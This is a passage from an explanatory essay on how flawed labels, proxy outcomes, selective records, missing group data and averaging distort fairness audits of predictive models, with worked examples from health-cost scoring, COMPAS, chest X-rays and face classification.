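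Extra information normally improves a prediction, but when a model is trained on a proxy, it can improve the prediction of the proxy while worsening the prediction of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove, for a broad class of models, that an input does harm if, with the remaining inputs held fixed, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. For example, two patients might have the same diagnoses, but one has always spent more because she lives near a good clinic. Her past bills help predict her higher future bills, but they aren't evidence of greater need. A developer who compared models by how well they predict cost would tend to choose the one with more inputs.

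Checking the choice of label doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method called AEquity. Its health-cost experiment used a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients to choose among total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as the label.

Sometimes no better label exists. *Towards a Just Theory of Measurement* (Andrus and Gilbert, 2019) discusses software that helps child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. Staff can rarely be certain that abuse occurred unless a child dies or nearly dies. The software therefore predicts whether someone will report the family again and whether the county will remove the child from the home. A family that nobody reports can look safe under both labels, however badly it treats its children. The hospital could use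 a second set of records, but the county has no comparable record of unreported abuse.

### Target specification bias

An outcome can be relevant and correctly recorded but still be the wrong target. In the 1990s, Rich Caruana and other computer scientists trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. It reached an AUC of 0.86. Another algorithm that produced readable rules learned from the same records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors could explain this pattern as the result of hospitals often sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to allocate beds might have sent these patients home.

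Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses this case to define a general problem called target specification bias, which is a mismatch between the variable decision-makers have in mind and the one the labels represent. The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if everyone received the same care, but the labels recorded who died under the care patients actually received. This mismatch can exist even when the labels are perfectly accurate.

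Let *X* be a patient's characteristics, *I* the treatment and *O* the outcome. A model trained on hospital records estimates E[*O* | *X*], the average outcome for such patients under current practice, where *I* depends on *X*. The doctors need E[*O* | *X*, do(*I* = *i*)], the average outcome if every such patient received treatment *i*. Suppose that 12% of patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, but hospitals send them to intensive care, where only 5% die. Other patients receive ordinary care, and 8% die. Ranking patients by recorded risk would give those with asthma the lowest priority for an intensive care bed, although they would have the highest priority if ranked by their risk under ordinary care.

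Noisy labels are a separate problem. A clerk may record a death as a survival, or a diagnostic test may miss a disease, and more careful recording or testing would reduce the error. In the pneumonia case, there was no sign of miscounted deaths. Data from more patients at the same hospital would have had the same bias, because the hospital would have kept treating asthma patients more intensively.

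Tal also distinguishes the problem from using cost as a proxy for health, where a developer can choose a better label. No hospital can record how its asthma patients would have fared under ordinary care, and withholding intensive care to find out would be unethical.

Tal's remedy comes from timekeeping. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of outside disturbance, which no laboratory can achieve. Scientists who run atomic clocks estimate how far each clock departs from that ideal and include the uncertainty in its stated accuracy. Developers of medical software could likewise specify the hypothetical conditions they mean, estimate how far real practice departs from them, and report accuracy with a margin for what they don't know.

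But any such estimate rests on assumptions about how treatment affects patients, and test scores can't confirm those assumptions. Tal accepts that methods for reporting this kind of information are at an early stage in machine learning. The asthma rule was exposed because the model was readable and doctors knew how their patients had been treated. That check was feasible without a better metric.

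### Combining several imperfect indicators

Counting chronic conditions instead of costs replaces one proxy with another. The count misses undiagnosed illnesses and gives mild and severe cases the same weight. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, propose combining several flawed proxies. They treat health as a latent variable, a quantity that is not observed directly but influences things people can record.

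Their model has two parts. If *H* is a patient's true health need, *Y*ⱼ is the *j*th indicator of it, *X* is the patient's earlier medical record and *S* is race, then in simplified form

*Y*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*H* + *e*ⱼ

*H* = *βX* + *γS* + *u*.

The first equation treats each indicator as a reflection of health plus an error *e*ⱼ, where *λ*ⱼ is how strongly the indicator responds to health. The second predicts health from the earlier record and race, and *u* is the part they don't explain. The eight indicators were total cost, avoidable cost, the number of chronic conditions, and five clinical measures such as blood pressure and HbA1c. The software estimates all the coefficients together from how the indicators vary with one another and with the patients' records. When it calculates risk scores, it gives every patient the same value of *S*, so two patients who differ only in race get the same score.

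Boeschoten and colleagues tried this on the synthetic health data. They couldn't reproduce the commercial score exactly, so they built a substitute whose ranking of patients had a correlation of 0.82 with the original. First they applied the adjustment for race to a model that predicted cost alone. Black patients still had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, though the gap was slightly smaller. When they predicted latent health instead, the gap nearly disappeared. They show the improvement in graphs but give no figure for the remaining difference.

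An extended model allows an indicator to be higher in one group than in another at the same level of health. It estimated that white patients' costs were 21.9% higher than those of equally healthy Black patients. (One of the paper's tables describes the opposite difference, but the original study found lower spending on Black patients.) Allowing for such differences did not make the risk scores any fairer.

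The method relies on the strong assumptions that relationships are linear, that errors are normally distributed, and that errors in different indicators are unrelated once health is held fixed. The last assumption is doubtful here because avoidable cost is part of total cost, so an error in one is likely to appear in the other. A patient who rarely sees a doctor will also tend to have both low bills and few diagnoses, however ill they are.

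A simple average shows why this matters. Suppose each of *k* indicators has an independent error with variance *σ*² and all of them share another error with variance *τ*². The variance of the error in their average is

*τ*² + *σ*²/*k*.

Adding indicators shrinks only the second term. If poor access to care lowers every indicator for Black patients, the model will underestimate how sick they are, and the close agreement between the indicators will make its estimates look well supported. Clinical measures help because they depend less on spending, but a hospital has them only for patients it has tested.

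### The dispute over COMPAS

Evaluators who agree on the label can also disagree about whether a system is fair. COMPAS is a commercial program that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and US courts have used it in decisions about bail and sentencing. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with those people's criminal records over the next two years. They called the program biased against Black defendants.

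Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the scores were fair because a high rating was about equally likely to be correct for either group. ProPublica's published counts support both sides' figures. Here a "positive" is a defendant with a new charge within two years, and a "flag" is a medium or high rating.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (share with a new charge) | 51% | 39% |
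| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

Among defendants with no new charge, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Yet among all the defendants it flagged, the shares of Black and white defendants who later faced a new charge differed by only four percentage points.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that this pattern follows from arithmetic. For a group of *N* people, *p* is the prevalence, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

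1. The number of true positives is *N* × *p* × TPR.
2. Precision is true positives divided by all flags, so the number of false positives is the number of true positives times (1 − precision) / precision.
3. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who are actually negative.

Putting these together gives

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR.

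If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates can match only if their prevalences also match or neither group has any false positives.

Suppose a classifier has a precision of 80% and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, but prevalence is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% in group B. With 1,000 people in each group, the counts are as follows.

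| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An auditor who allows a gap of up to five points in precision passes the classifier, because its precision gap is zero. Another auditor who allows the same gap in false positive rates fails it, because that gap is 15 points. Neither has made a mistake, and they would still disagree if they tested a million people.

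The developer can't satisfy everyone by changing which errors the classifier makes. Raising group B's false positive rate to 20% would satisfy the second auditor, but precision in group B would fall to 50%. Lowering group A's true positive rate to 20% would equalise both precision and false positive rates, but the classifier would miss four in five of group A's positives. The hospital network's classifier had the reverse pattern, equal error rates but unequal precision, because high costs were twice as common in one group as in the other.

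Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. If a score is calibrated in each group, the two groups can't have both the same average score for positives and the same average score for negatives, unless prevalence is equal or prediction is perfect.

### A conflict of values or a mistake in measurement

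On one view, the COMPAS dispute has nothing to do with measurement error, because fairness has no true value to measure until someone defines it. Equal error rates suit defendants and equal precision suits judges, matching the two viewpoints Mitchell and colleagues describe. Better statistics won't settle which to choose, because the choice is moral and political.

Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) argue against equalising error rates in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, using a model that estimates people's risk of lung cancer. If doctors recommend a scan to everyone whose risk exceeds 2%, they miss 44% of Hispanic people with the disease, 28% of Asian people, 13% of white people and 10% of Black people. These rates differ because risk is distributed differently in each group. Bringing all four to about 15% would mean lowering the threshold to 1.1% for Hispanic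 people and raising it to 2.3% for Black people. Doctors would then scan some Hispanic people who could expect more harm than benefit, and turn away some Black people who could expect to benefit.

That argument depends on sound risk estimates and on a threshold set at the point where a scan starts to benefit the patient. It is harder to apply to bail. Detention harms the defendant and any benefit goes to the public, so there is no level of risk above which detention is good for the defendant. Coots and colleagues want designers to compare the consequences of decisions. In court, someone would still have to weigh the harm of wrongly detaining a person against the benefit of preventing a crime.

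The purpose of a system can narrow the choice of metric. Obermeyer and colleagues also faced several fairness metrics that could not all be satisfied. They chose calibration for health because the programme existed to help people with complex health needs. Courts have no such agreed purpose, since they must protect both the public and the defendant.

Even if the dispute over fairness metrics is a conflict of values, people can still draw invalid conclusions from those metrics. Equal precision is good evidence that a flag means the same thing in both groups, but poor evidence that the system is fair. A claim of fairness based on precision alone has a validity problem, even when every figure is correct. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as an essentially contested construct, one whose meaning people dispute for good reasons, and they want evaluators to say which meaning their metric is based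 on.

Whether the 15-point gap is an undetected failure therefore depends on what the people in charge needed. If they needed similar false positive rates and their auditor reported only precision, the measurement hid a failure from them. If they knew about both metrics and deliberately chose precision, nothing was hidden, though others may think they chose badly. (A developer may also pick whichever metric passes, which is a problem of incentives.)

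Errors in the label can also cause part of the conflict. COMPAS's critics and defenders both used new charges as a proxy for new crimes, and people who behave alike may face different chances of arrest. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle which found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Suppose half the people in groups A and B reoffend, but the police catch every offender in group A and only two in five in group B. The records will show prevalences of 50% and 20%, as in the worked example, and the auditors will disagree over a difference that exists only in the records.

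## Labels and records that are wrong more often for some groups

Patchy police records can make two groups that behave alike look different, and they can also hide or reverse a real difference. The hospital network could predict illness instead of cost and still get a misleading score if its doctors diagnose one group less often than another.

### Random, group-dependent and correlated errors

Survey researchers separate errors of measurement, such as a wrong answer on a form, from errors of representation, such as leaving people out of the sample. Schenk, Kern and Buskirk (2025) apply this division to machine-learning data in *Fares on Fairness*. A missed diagnosis is an error of measurement, while a loan dataset with no outcomes for rejected applicants has an error of representation. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) further divides errors in human labels into parts due to the item,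 the labeller and the labelling conditions.

Random label error affects every record with the same probability, regardless of the person's group or the model's prediction, but it can still make a model look less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% in two groups of 1,000 people, and clerical errors reverse 5% of all labels. If 200 people in one group are ill, its records show 230 ill people, of whom 190 are ill and 40 are healthy. The model flags 152 of the 190 and 2 of the 40, so its measured true positive rate is 154/230, or 67%. If only 50 people in the other group are ill, half of those recorded as ill are healthy, and the measured rate is 42.5%. The clerical errors create this gap of more than 24 points even though the model works equally well for both groups.

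Group-dependent error is more common in some groups than in others. Correlated error falls on the same cases that the model gets wrong, so the label and the model agree on a false answer. The two often occur together because developers usually train and test a model on the same kind of records. A model trained on a group's incomplete records learns to recognise the patients whom doctors tend to diagnose. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found in experiments that biased training labels harmed fairness considerably more than having too few people from the disadvantaged group, and had a marked effect on that group's true positive rate.

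### A comparison that comes out backwards

Groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, of whom 200 are ill. Group A's records are complete, and the model flags 160 of its 200 patients, a true positive rate of 80%. Group B's records show only 100 of its 200 patients as ill. The model flags 100 of the 200 patients in group B, along with 40 of the 800 healthy people. Its measured performance in group B depends on how many of the 100 patients it flags are recorded as ill.

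| Group B | True values | Model finds exactly the recorded patients | Recording and detection are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those with recorded illness | – | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Flagged, among everyone else | – | 40 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| True positive rate | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 4.4% | 10% |
| Precision | 71% | 71% | 36% |

If the model finds exactly the recorded patients, an auditor will conclude that it works better for group B (100%) than for group A (80%). In fact, it misses half of group B's patients and a fifth of group A's.

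If the chance that an ill patient is recorded doesn't depend on whether the model detects the illness, the recorded patients are a representative sample of all the patients, and the measured true positive rate is correct. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) proves that this holds however many patients the records miss, as long as no healthy person is labeled "ill". But the measured false positive rate doubles, because the 50 unrecorded patients whom the model correctly flags count as false alarms. An auditor who compared false positive rates would therefore penalize the model for these correct detections.

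Doctors and models are unlikely to miss illness independently, because severe illness is easier for both to spot. A model will therefore usually detect a larger share of the sick patients whose illness was recorded than of those whose illness was not, and its measured true positive rate will be too high.

### Labels made by a similar model

Errors correlate most strongly when software produces the labels. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) studied models that outline the bones and discs of the neck on MRI scans. Experts had outlined about 40% of the scans in their dataset, and a model trained on the experts' work had outlined the rest. To test how such labels affect an audit, they trained one model on the mixed labels and a second on expert labels alone. They then compared the first model's outlines of 76 new scans with experts' outlines and with the second model's, scoring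 each comparison with Dice, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

The model's outlines scored 0.897 against the experts' outlines and 0.973 against the other model's. Both models had learned partly from the same expert labels, so they made similar mistakes, and the second comparison counted each shared mistake as correct.

None of 63 fairness tests found a statistically significant difference between groups when experts supplied the labels, but 11 did when the model supplied them, all involving age. The gap between the best and worst age groups was smaller with the model's labels, at 0.6 points instead of 2.7, but it was significant because the scores within each age group were about a quarter as spread out. Juni and colleagues consider the age gap real but too small to matter to patients.

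Machine-made labels can also exaggerate a gap. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?*, found that automated outlines of breast tumours were worse for younger patients, even after accounting for the source of the scans. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) calls the result a biased ruler, because nobody can properly measure how well a model serves younger patients if their labels are less accurate.

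Checking labels with more models is a weak remedy because models often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the pairing of questions. Software that searches for wrong labels can also miss systematic errors, because it looks for disagreement between the labels and a model trained on them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that the errors in a set of 400,000 labelled documents were so systematic that a model learned them and predicted the wrong labels with high confidence.

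### Outcomes known only after one decision

Selective labels exist only for people who received a particular decision. A bank, for example, has repayment records only for people it lent to. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) describes the same problem in police searches, where officers learn whether someone is carrying contraband only by searching them. In bail cases the selection happens twice, first when a judge sets bail and again when the defendant either pays it or stays in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that risk tools therefore have no data on how people who stayed in jail would have behaved if released.

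Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and the bank lends to 900 from group A and 600 from group B. A new model correctly predicts repayment for 90% of the borrowers in each group, but the bank can't check the model's predictions for the applicants it refused. If those predictions are all wrong, the model's accuracy over all applicants is 81% in group A and 54% in group B. If they are all right, it is 91% in group A and 94% in group B. The model could therefore be 37 points less accurate for group B than for group A (54% against 91%), even though it scores 90% on the borrowers in both groups.

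Analysts can narrow these ranges by assuming that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among applicants with the same recorded details, those refused would have repaid as often as those accepted. They can then use borrowers to represent similar applicants who got no loan. If the bank accepted one in four applicants of a given type, each borrower of that type counts four times.

The assumption fails if the people making decisions had relevant information that isn't in the file. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that judges probably have such information, and it gives methods for calculating a range of possible performance instead of a single figure. Weighting also fails for people who never receive the decision, such as defendants legally ineligible for bail, because the data contain no similar people who did. *Learning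 under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling such gaps with the experts' own judgement wherever they consistently agree. This works if the experts are right, but any prejudice they all share would be recorded as fact.

Court data can partly solve this problem, because courts often assign cases to judges almost at random and some judges are more lenient than others. Researchers can take the defendants whom a lenient judge released, have an algorithm pick the riskiest of them to detain until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compare the results with the stricter judge's. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier studies that used this approach and found that algorithms could outperform some judges at reducing reoffending. The comparison doesn't cover defendants whom even the most lenient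 judge would detain.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether a different algorithm could be more accurate for both groups without being less fair, a question that regulators and courts also ask. They measure accuracy by the error rate and fairness by the difference in selection rates. For those measures, they can sometimes show, without assuming anything about the missing outcomes, that such an algorithm exists. Their method then builds one that improves accuracy for both groups whatever those outcomes would have been. The October 2026 draft does not yet apply the method to real data. Liu and colleagues also warn that the accuracy figures companies document under the EU's AI Act may leave out the people for whom an error matters most.

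### Missing, late and guessed group membership

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to each, and many organisations don't know, sometimes because the information arrives too late. Balagopalan reports in a doctoral thesis, *Operationalizing Reliable Machine Learning* (2025), that delays in recording patients' demographic details can distort estimates of disparities. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025), which Balagopalan co-wrote, gives the detailed figures.

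The researchers had time-stamped records for 5.3 million adults at primary-care practices in all 50 US states. Race or ethnicity had reached the database late for 73% of them, and more than 60 days late for over half. The timestamps let the researchers reconstruct what an auditor would have seen at any date. They took 1.8 million patients from the first quarter of 2018 and used the 59% whose race was on file when the quarter ended to calculate how common three diagnoses, two procedures and a blood-sugar test were in each racial group. They then repeated the calculation as the missing entries arrived, keeping the health data fixed.

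The early estimates were mostly too low, because patients with late entries tended to be older and less healthy and to see doctors more often. For example, the estimated share of Hispanic patients who had the blood-sugar test was 5.6 percentage points too low. Errors in the same direction partly cancel when an auditor subtracts one group's rate from another's. For that test, the average error was 4.8 points for a single group's rate but 1.3 points for the difference between two groups.

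The distortions were larger in smaller areas. In Arkansas, the first estimate showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients. An estimate for the same quarter made three years later showed a gap of more than five points. At individual practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than 10 points. Small groups also add sampling noise. Gosciak and colleagues studied differences in health and care rather than a model's errors, but an auditor who calculates error rates by race drops the same patients.

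Organisations that lack this information often guess it from names and addresses. The team tried a standard method for doing this, which gives each patient a probability of belonging to each group. It identified Hispanic patients (AUC 0.94) much better than American Indian and Alaska Native patients (AUC 0.68). It brought estimates for single groups closer to the final figures, but significantly improved comparisons between groups for only three of the six health measures.

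Wrong guesses about which group people belong to tend to shrink the measured gap between groups, because each group's figure becomes a mixture of the two. Suppose a model's true positive rates are 80% and 50% in two groups with equal numbers of patients, and the guessing method assigns a random 20% of each group to the other. The measured rates are then 74% and 56%, so the measured gap is 18 points instead of 30. An auditor who allows gaps of up to 20 points would pass the model.

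Asking people to state their own race doesn't solve every problem. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* linked medical records to US Census data and found that the two sources often had conflicting information about the same person, which led to different conclusions about health disparities.

### How much error would change the verdict

An auditor who suspects that records are incomplete, but doesn't know by how much, can use sensitivity analysis to work out how incomplete they would have to be to overturn the result. In the reversed comparison, the model flagged all 100 recorded patients in group B and 40 other people. If the records miss *h* patients, the true positive rate is lowest when the model flagged none of those *h* patients, which gives 100/(100 + *h*). It is highest when as many of them as possible are among the 40.

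| Patients missing from group B's records | Share of group B's records that are wrong | Lowest possible true positive rate | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 80% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 67% | 93% |
| 75 | 7.5% | 57% | 80% |
| 100 | 10% | 50% | 70% |

Group A's rate is 80%, so the claim that the model works better for group B is in doubt if more than 25 of group B's 1,000 records are wrong, and certainly false if more than 75 are.

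Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova introduced this kind of analysis for COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020). They assumed that the police catch every Black reoffender but miss some white ones, and that nobody is falsely arrested. They used this simplification, which they don't take literally, to represent the extra white reoffenders whom the records miss.

They examined whether the racial gap in error rates exists only because more Black than white defendants had new charges. Out of every 1,000 white defendants in ProPublica's data, about 394 had a new charge, and COMPAS had flagged 206 of them. It had also flagged 142 of the 606 who had no new charge. Suppose 120 of those 606 had reoffended without being caught, which would make the true reoffending rates of Black and white defendants equal. If COMPAS had flagged all 120, the white false positive rate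 would be 22/486, or 5%, and the true positive rate 326/514, or 63%. If it had flagged none, the rates would be 29% and 40%. The Black rates were 45% and 72%, outside both ranges. Under these assumptions, equal reoffending would not have removed the gap in either rate.

Other conclusions were easier to overturn. COMPAS passed a test of equal calibration, but it would have failed if 20 white people with a score of 8 had reoffended without being arrested. The same test showed that a risk score built on Pennsylvania sentencing data overestimated white offenders' risk. That score would have passed if 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest and those offenders had the right mix of scores.

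Fogliato and colleagues derived each of their formulas by hand. Fawkes and colleagues automated the work and extended it to other problems with the data. Their method needs only each person's group, the model's prediction and the recorded outcome.

1. The auditor draws a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, to show how the recorded data differ from the data the auditor wants. For a flawed label, the graph includes both the true outcome and the recorded one.
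2. The auditor chooses a number that sets how bad the problem may be, such as the largest share of labels that could be wrong, and adds any other assumptions, such as the absence of false arrests.
3. A program searches all the causal models that fit the graph, the data and the assumptions for the highest and lowest possible values of the fairness metric.
4. The auditor raises the limit and repeats the search until the range is too wide to support a conclusion.

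The search is manageable because each variable has only a few possible values, so one variable can depend on another in only finitely many ways. If the program stops early, its range may be wider than necessary but will still contain the true value.

The team modelled three problems: flawed outcome labels, selection of who appears in the data, and policies that change the outcome. For example, when a bank charges some customers higher interest, they become more likely to default, and so look like worse risks in the bank's records. The paper lists twelve datasets that involve a real decision. All twelve had at least one of these problems, and eight had all three.

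For their main experiment, they trained 18 classifiers on each of 14 standard fairness datasets, using three types of model and six fairness criteria. Equal selection rates were the least fragile criterion, as expected, because they don't depend on outcomes and so aren't affected by errors in them. Equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates were more fragile, and equalized odds, which is measured by the larger of those two gaps, was more fragile still. Predictive parity was generally the most fragile, though the order varied between datasets. For one classifier trained on census data to satisfy equalized odds, 5% wrong labels combined with 5% missing people was enough to allow the largest gap mathematically possible.

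These are worst cases, and real errors are unlikely to fall in the most damaging places. A metric that is less sensitive to errors isn't necessarily the right one, either. Equal selection rates don't measure mistakes, and in the health programme that ranked patients by cost they would have led to the wrong conclusion. The ranges depend on the assumptions. If the auditor assumes that recording and detection are independent among the ill, the range for the true positive rate shrinks to a single value, which is wrong if the assumption is wrong. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise first running the analysis with as few assumptions as possible, to show which of the assumptions added later produce the result.

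### Error that depends on the treatment

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, try to correct the effect of wrong labels on a model rather than estimate how bad it could be. They predict what will happen to someone with or without a treatment, when the treatment can also change how often the record is wrong. In the data on cost and health need, they found that among patients who had no such need, high costs wrongly indicated it for 64% of those enrolled in the programme and 37% of those not enrolled. Closer supervision may have raised the enrolled patients' costs, but the programme also selected patients with high predicted costs, which alone could produce a similar pattern.

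For people who receive treatment *t*, let *α*ₜ be the share without the outcome whose records wrongly show it, and *β*ₜ the share with the outcome whose records miss it. Then

recorded rate = (1 − *β*ₜ) × true rate + *α*ₜ × (1 − true rate),

which rearranges to

true rate = (recorded rate − *α*ₜ) / (1 − *α*ₜ − *β*ₜ).

If *α*ₜ is 10%, *β*ₜ is 30% and the records show the outcome in 34% of patients, the true rate is 0.24/0.6, or 40%.

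The two error rates are hard to estimate because the true outcome is unknown. Guerdan and colleagues use anchors, which are cases where outside knowledge supplies the true rate. The recorded rate equals *α*ₜ among patients who certainly don't have the outcome, and 1 − *β*ₜ among those who certainly do. A reliable estimate of how common the outcome is overall gives a third equation, and any two of the three are enough to find both error rates. The method then adjusts the penalties used in training so that, on average, they match those the true labels would have given. It also gives extra weight to people who received a treatment that similar people rarely get.

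On simulated data, where the true outcomes were known, models trained this way were 73% to 75% accurate when the researchers supplied the true error rates, close to the 77% of a model trained on the true outcomes. With estimated error rates, accuracy was 65% to 69%. A model that accounted for neither label errors nor treatment was 47% to 56% accurate. But when the two error rates were equal, accounting for treatment but not label errors worked slightly better than the full correction.

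The team also deliberately corrupted the labels in data from an Oregon health-insurance lottery and a job-training trial. When the error rates were known, the corrected models did about as well as one trained on the true outcomes. They did badly when the researchers assumed that some people were certain to have the outcome, because the highest estimated risk in the Oregon data was only 85%. The researchers could discover this mistake because they had the original labels, which someone using the method on a real problem would not have.

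The method relies on four assumptions. Recording errors must be equally common among all kinds of people with the same true outcome and treatment. Each record must reflect the treatment the person received. No unrecorded factor may affect both treatment and outcome, and everyone must have had some chance of each treatment. The first assumption rules out the group-dependent error in the worked example, and Guerdan and colleagues accept that it can be unreasonable. They suggest combining their method with others that allow a separate error rate for each group. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives a similar correction for language models that grade answers, using human graders with known error rates. This correction assumes that the human's and the model's mistakes are independent among answers with the same correct grade, which is doubtful if the same answers are hard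 for both to judge.

None of these methods can learn the error rates from the flawed records alone, so someone has to supply them, which is much easier in some settings than in others. Of the 900 people in group B whose records show no illness, 100 are ill, so doctors who examined a random 100 of the 900 would expect to find about 11 missed cases. A bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, at some cost. No comparable check identifies people who committed crimes but were never arrested for them.

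## Averages that hide groups

Even with a suitable metric and a correct label for every person, an average can conceal a failure. Take two models tested on the same 10,000 people. The first is right about 95% of the people in every group. The second is right about 97% of 9,500 people and only 60% of the other 500. Its overall accuracy is

(0.97 × 9,500 + 0.60 × 500) / 10,000 = 95.15%,

so it beats the first model by 15 correct answers. Among the 500, it makes 200 mistakes where the first model makes 25.

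Overall accuracy is an average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the test set. A 35-point drop in accuracy for a group with a 5% share lowers overall accuracy by 1.75 points, and a two-point gain for everyone else more than offsets it. With a pass mark of 92%, the second model would pass even if it were wrong about all 500.

### Groups that nobody had scored separately

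*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, using official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type, so the study could measure error rates separately for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned men and women. The highest error rate of any program was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

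Existing benchmarks contained too few darker-skinned women for their average scores to reveal the high error rate for this group. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark with photographs of 500 public figures, they made up 4.4% of the people. (The paper's caption assigns that percentage to another benchmark, but its other numbers fit only IJB-A.) An error rate of 34.7% in a group that small adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. The companies could have run the same test, since it needed only public photographs and someone to label them.

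A failure is harder to find when the records contain nothing that identifies the group. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a model trained on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. When a radiologist looked through its mistakes, many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. (If all three figures used the same comparison X-rays, the overall AUC should be about 0.91, so the comparison groups may have differed.)

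Four in five of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the average mostly reflected patients doctors had already treated. The model was worst at finding untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, a model had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this gap is unlikely to harm patients, because the disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding. The labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so the model may also be better than its score suggests.

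### Fair by race and by sex, but not by both

Reporting scores separately by race and by sex can still miss a failure that affects one combination of the two. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that selects every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. With 100 people in each combination, it selects 100 of the 200 people in each race and 100 of the 200 in each sex, but no Black women or white men.

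| | Men | Women | Share of both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| White | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Share of both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a classifier never selects Black women or white men, an auditor can still find no gap in selection rates when comparing them by race alone or by sex alone.

Real classifiers are less extreme, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for making classifiers fairer often equalised results for each attribute separately but left substantial gaps between intersectional groups, which are defined by a combination of attributes.

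### Accuracy on the line

Averages have also influenced what researchers believe about robustness. To study distribution shift, researchers train many models on data from one setting, then test each model on held-out data from that setting (familiar data) and on data from a new setting (shifted data). When they plot each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data, the points often lie close to a rising line. They call this pattern "accuracy on the line". Many have taken it as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare, because relying on one would raise a model's accuracy on familiar data and lower its accuracy on shifted data.

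Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the line can result from averaging over unlike examples. The chest X-ray result that MIT EECS summarised comes from this study. Three hypothetical models show how the pattern can arise.

| Model | Familiar data | 700 ordinary shifted images | 300 unusual shifted images | All 1,000 shifted images |
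|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 60% | 67.0% |
| B | 85% | 80% | 55% | 72.5% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 50% | 78.0% |

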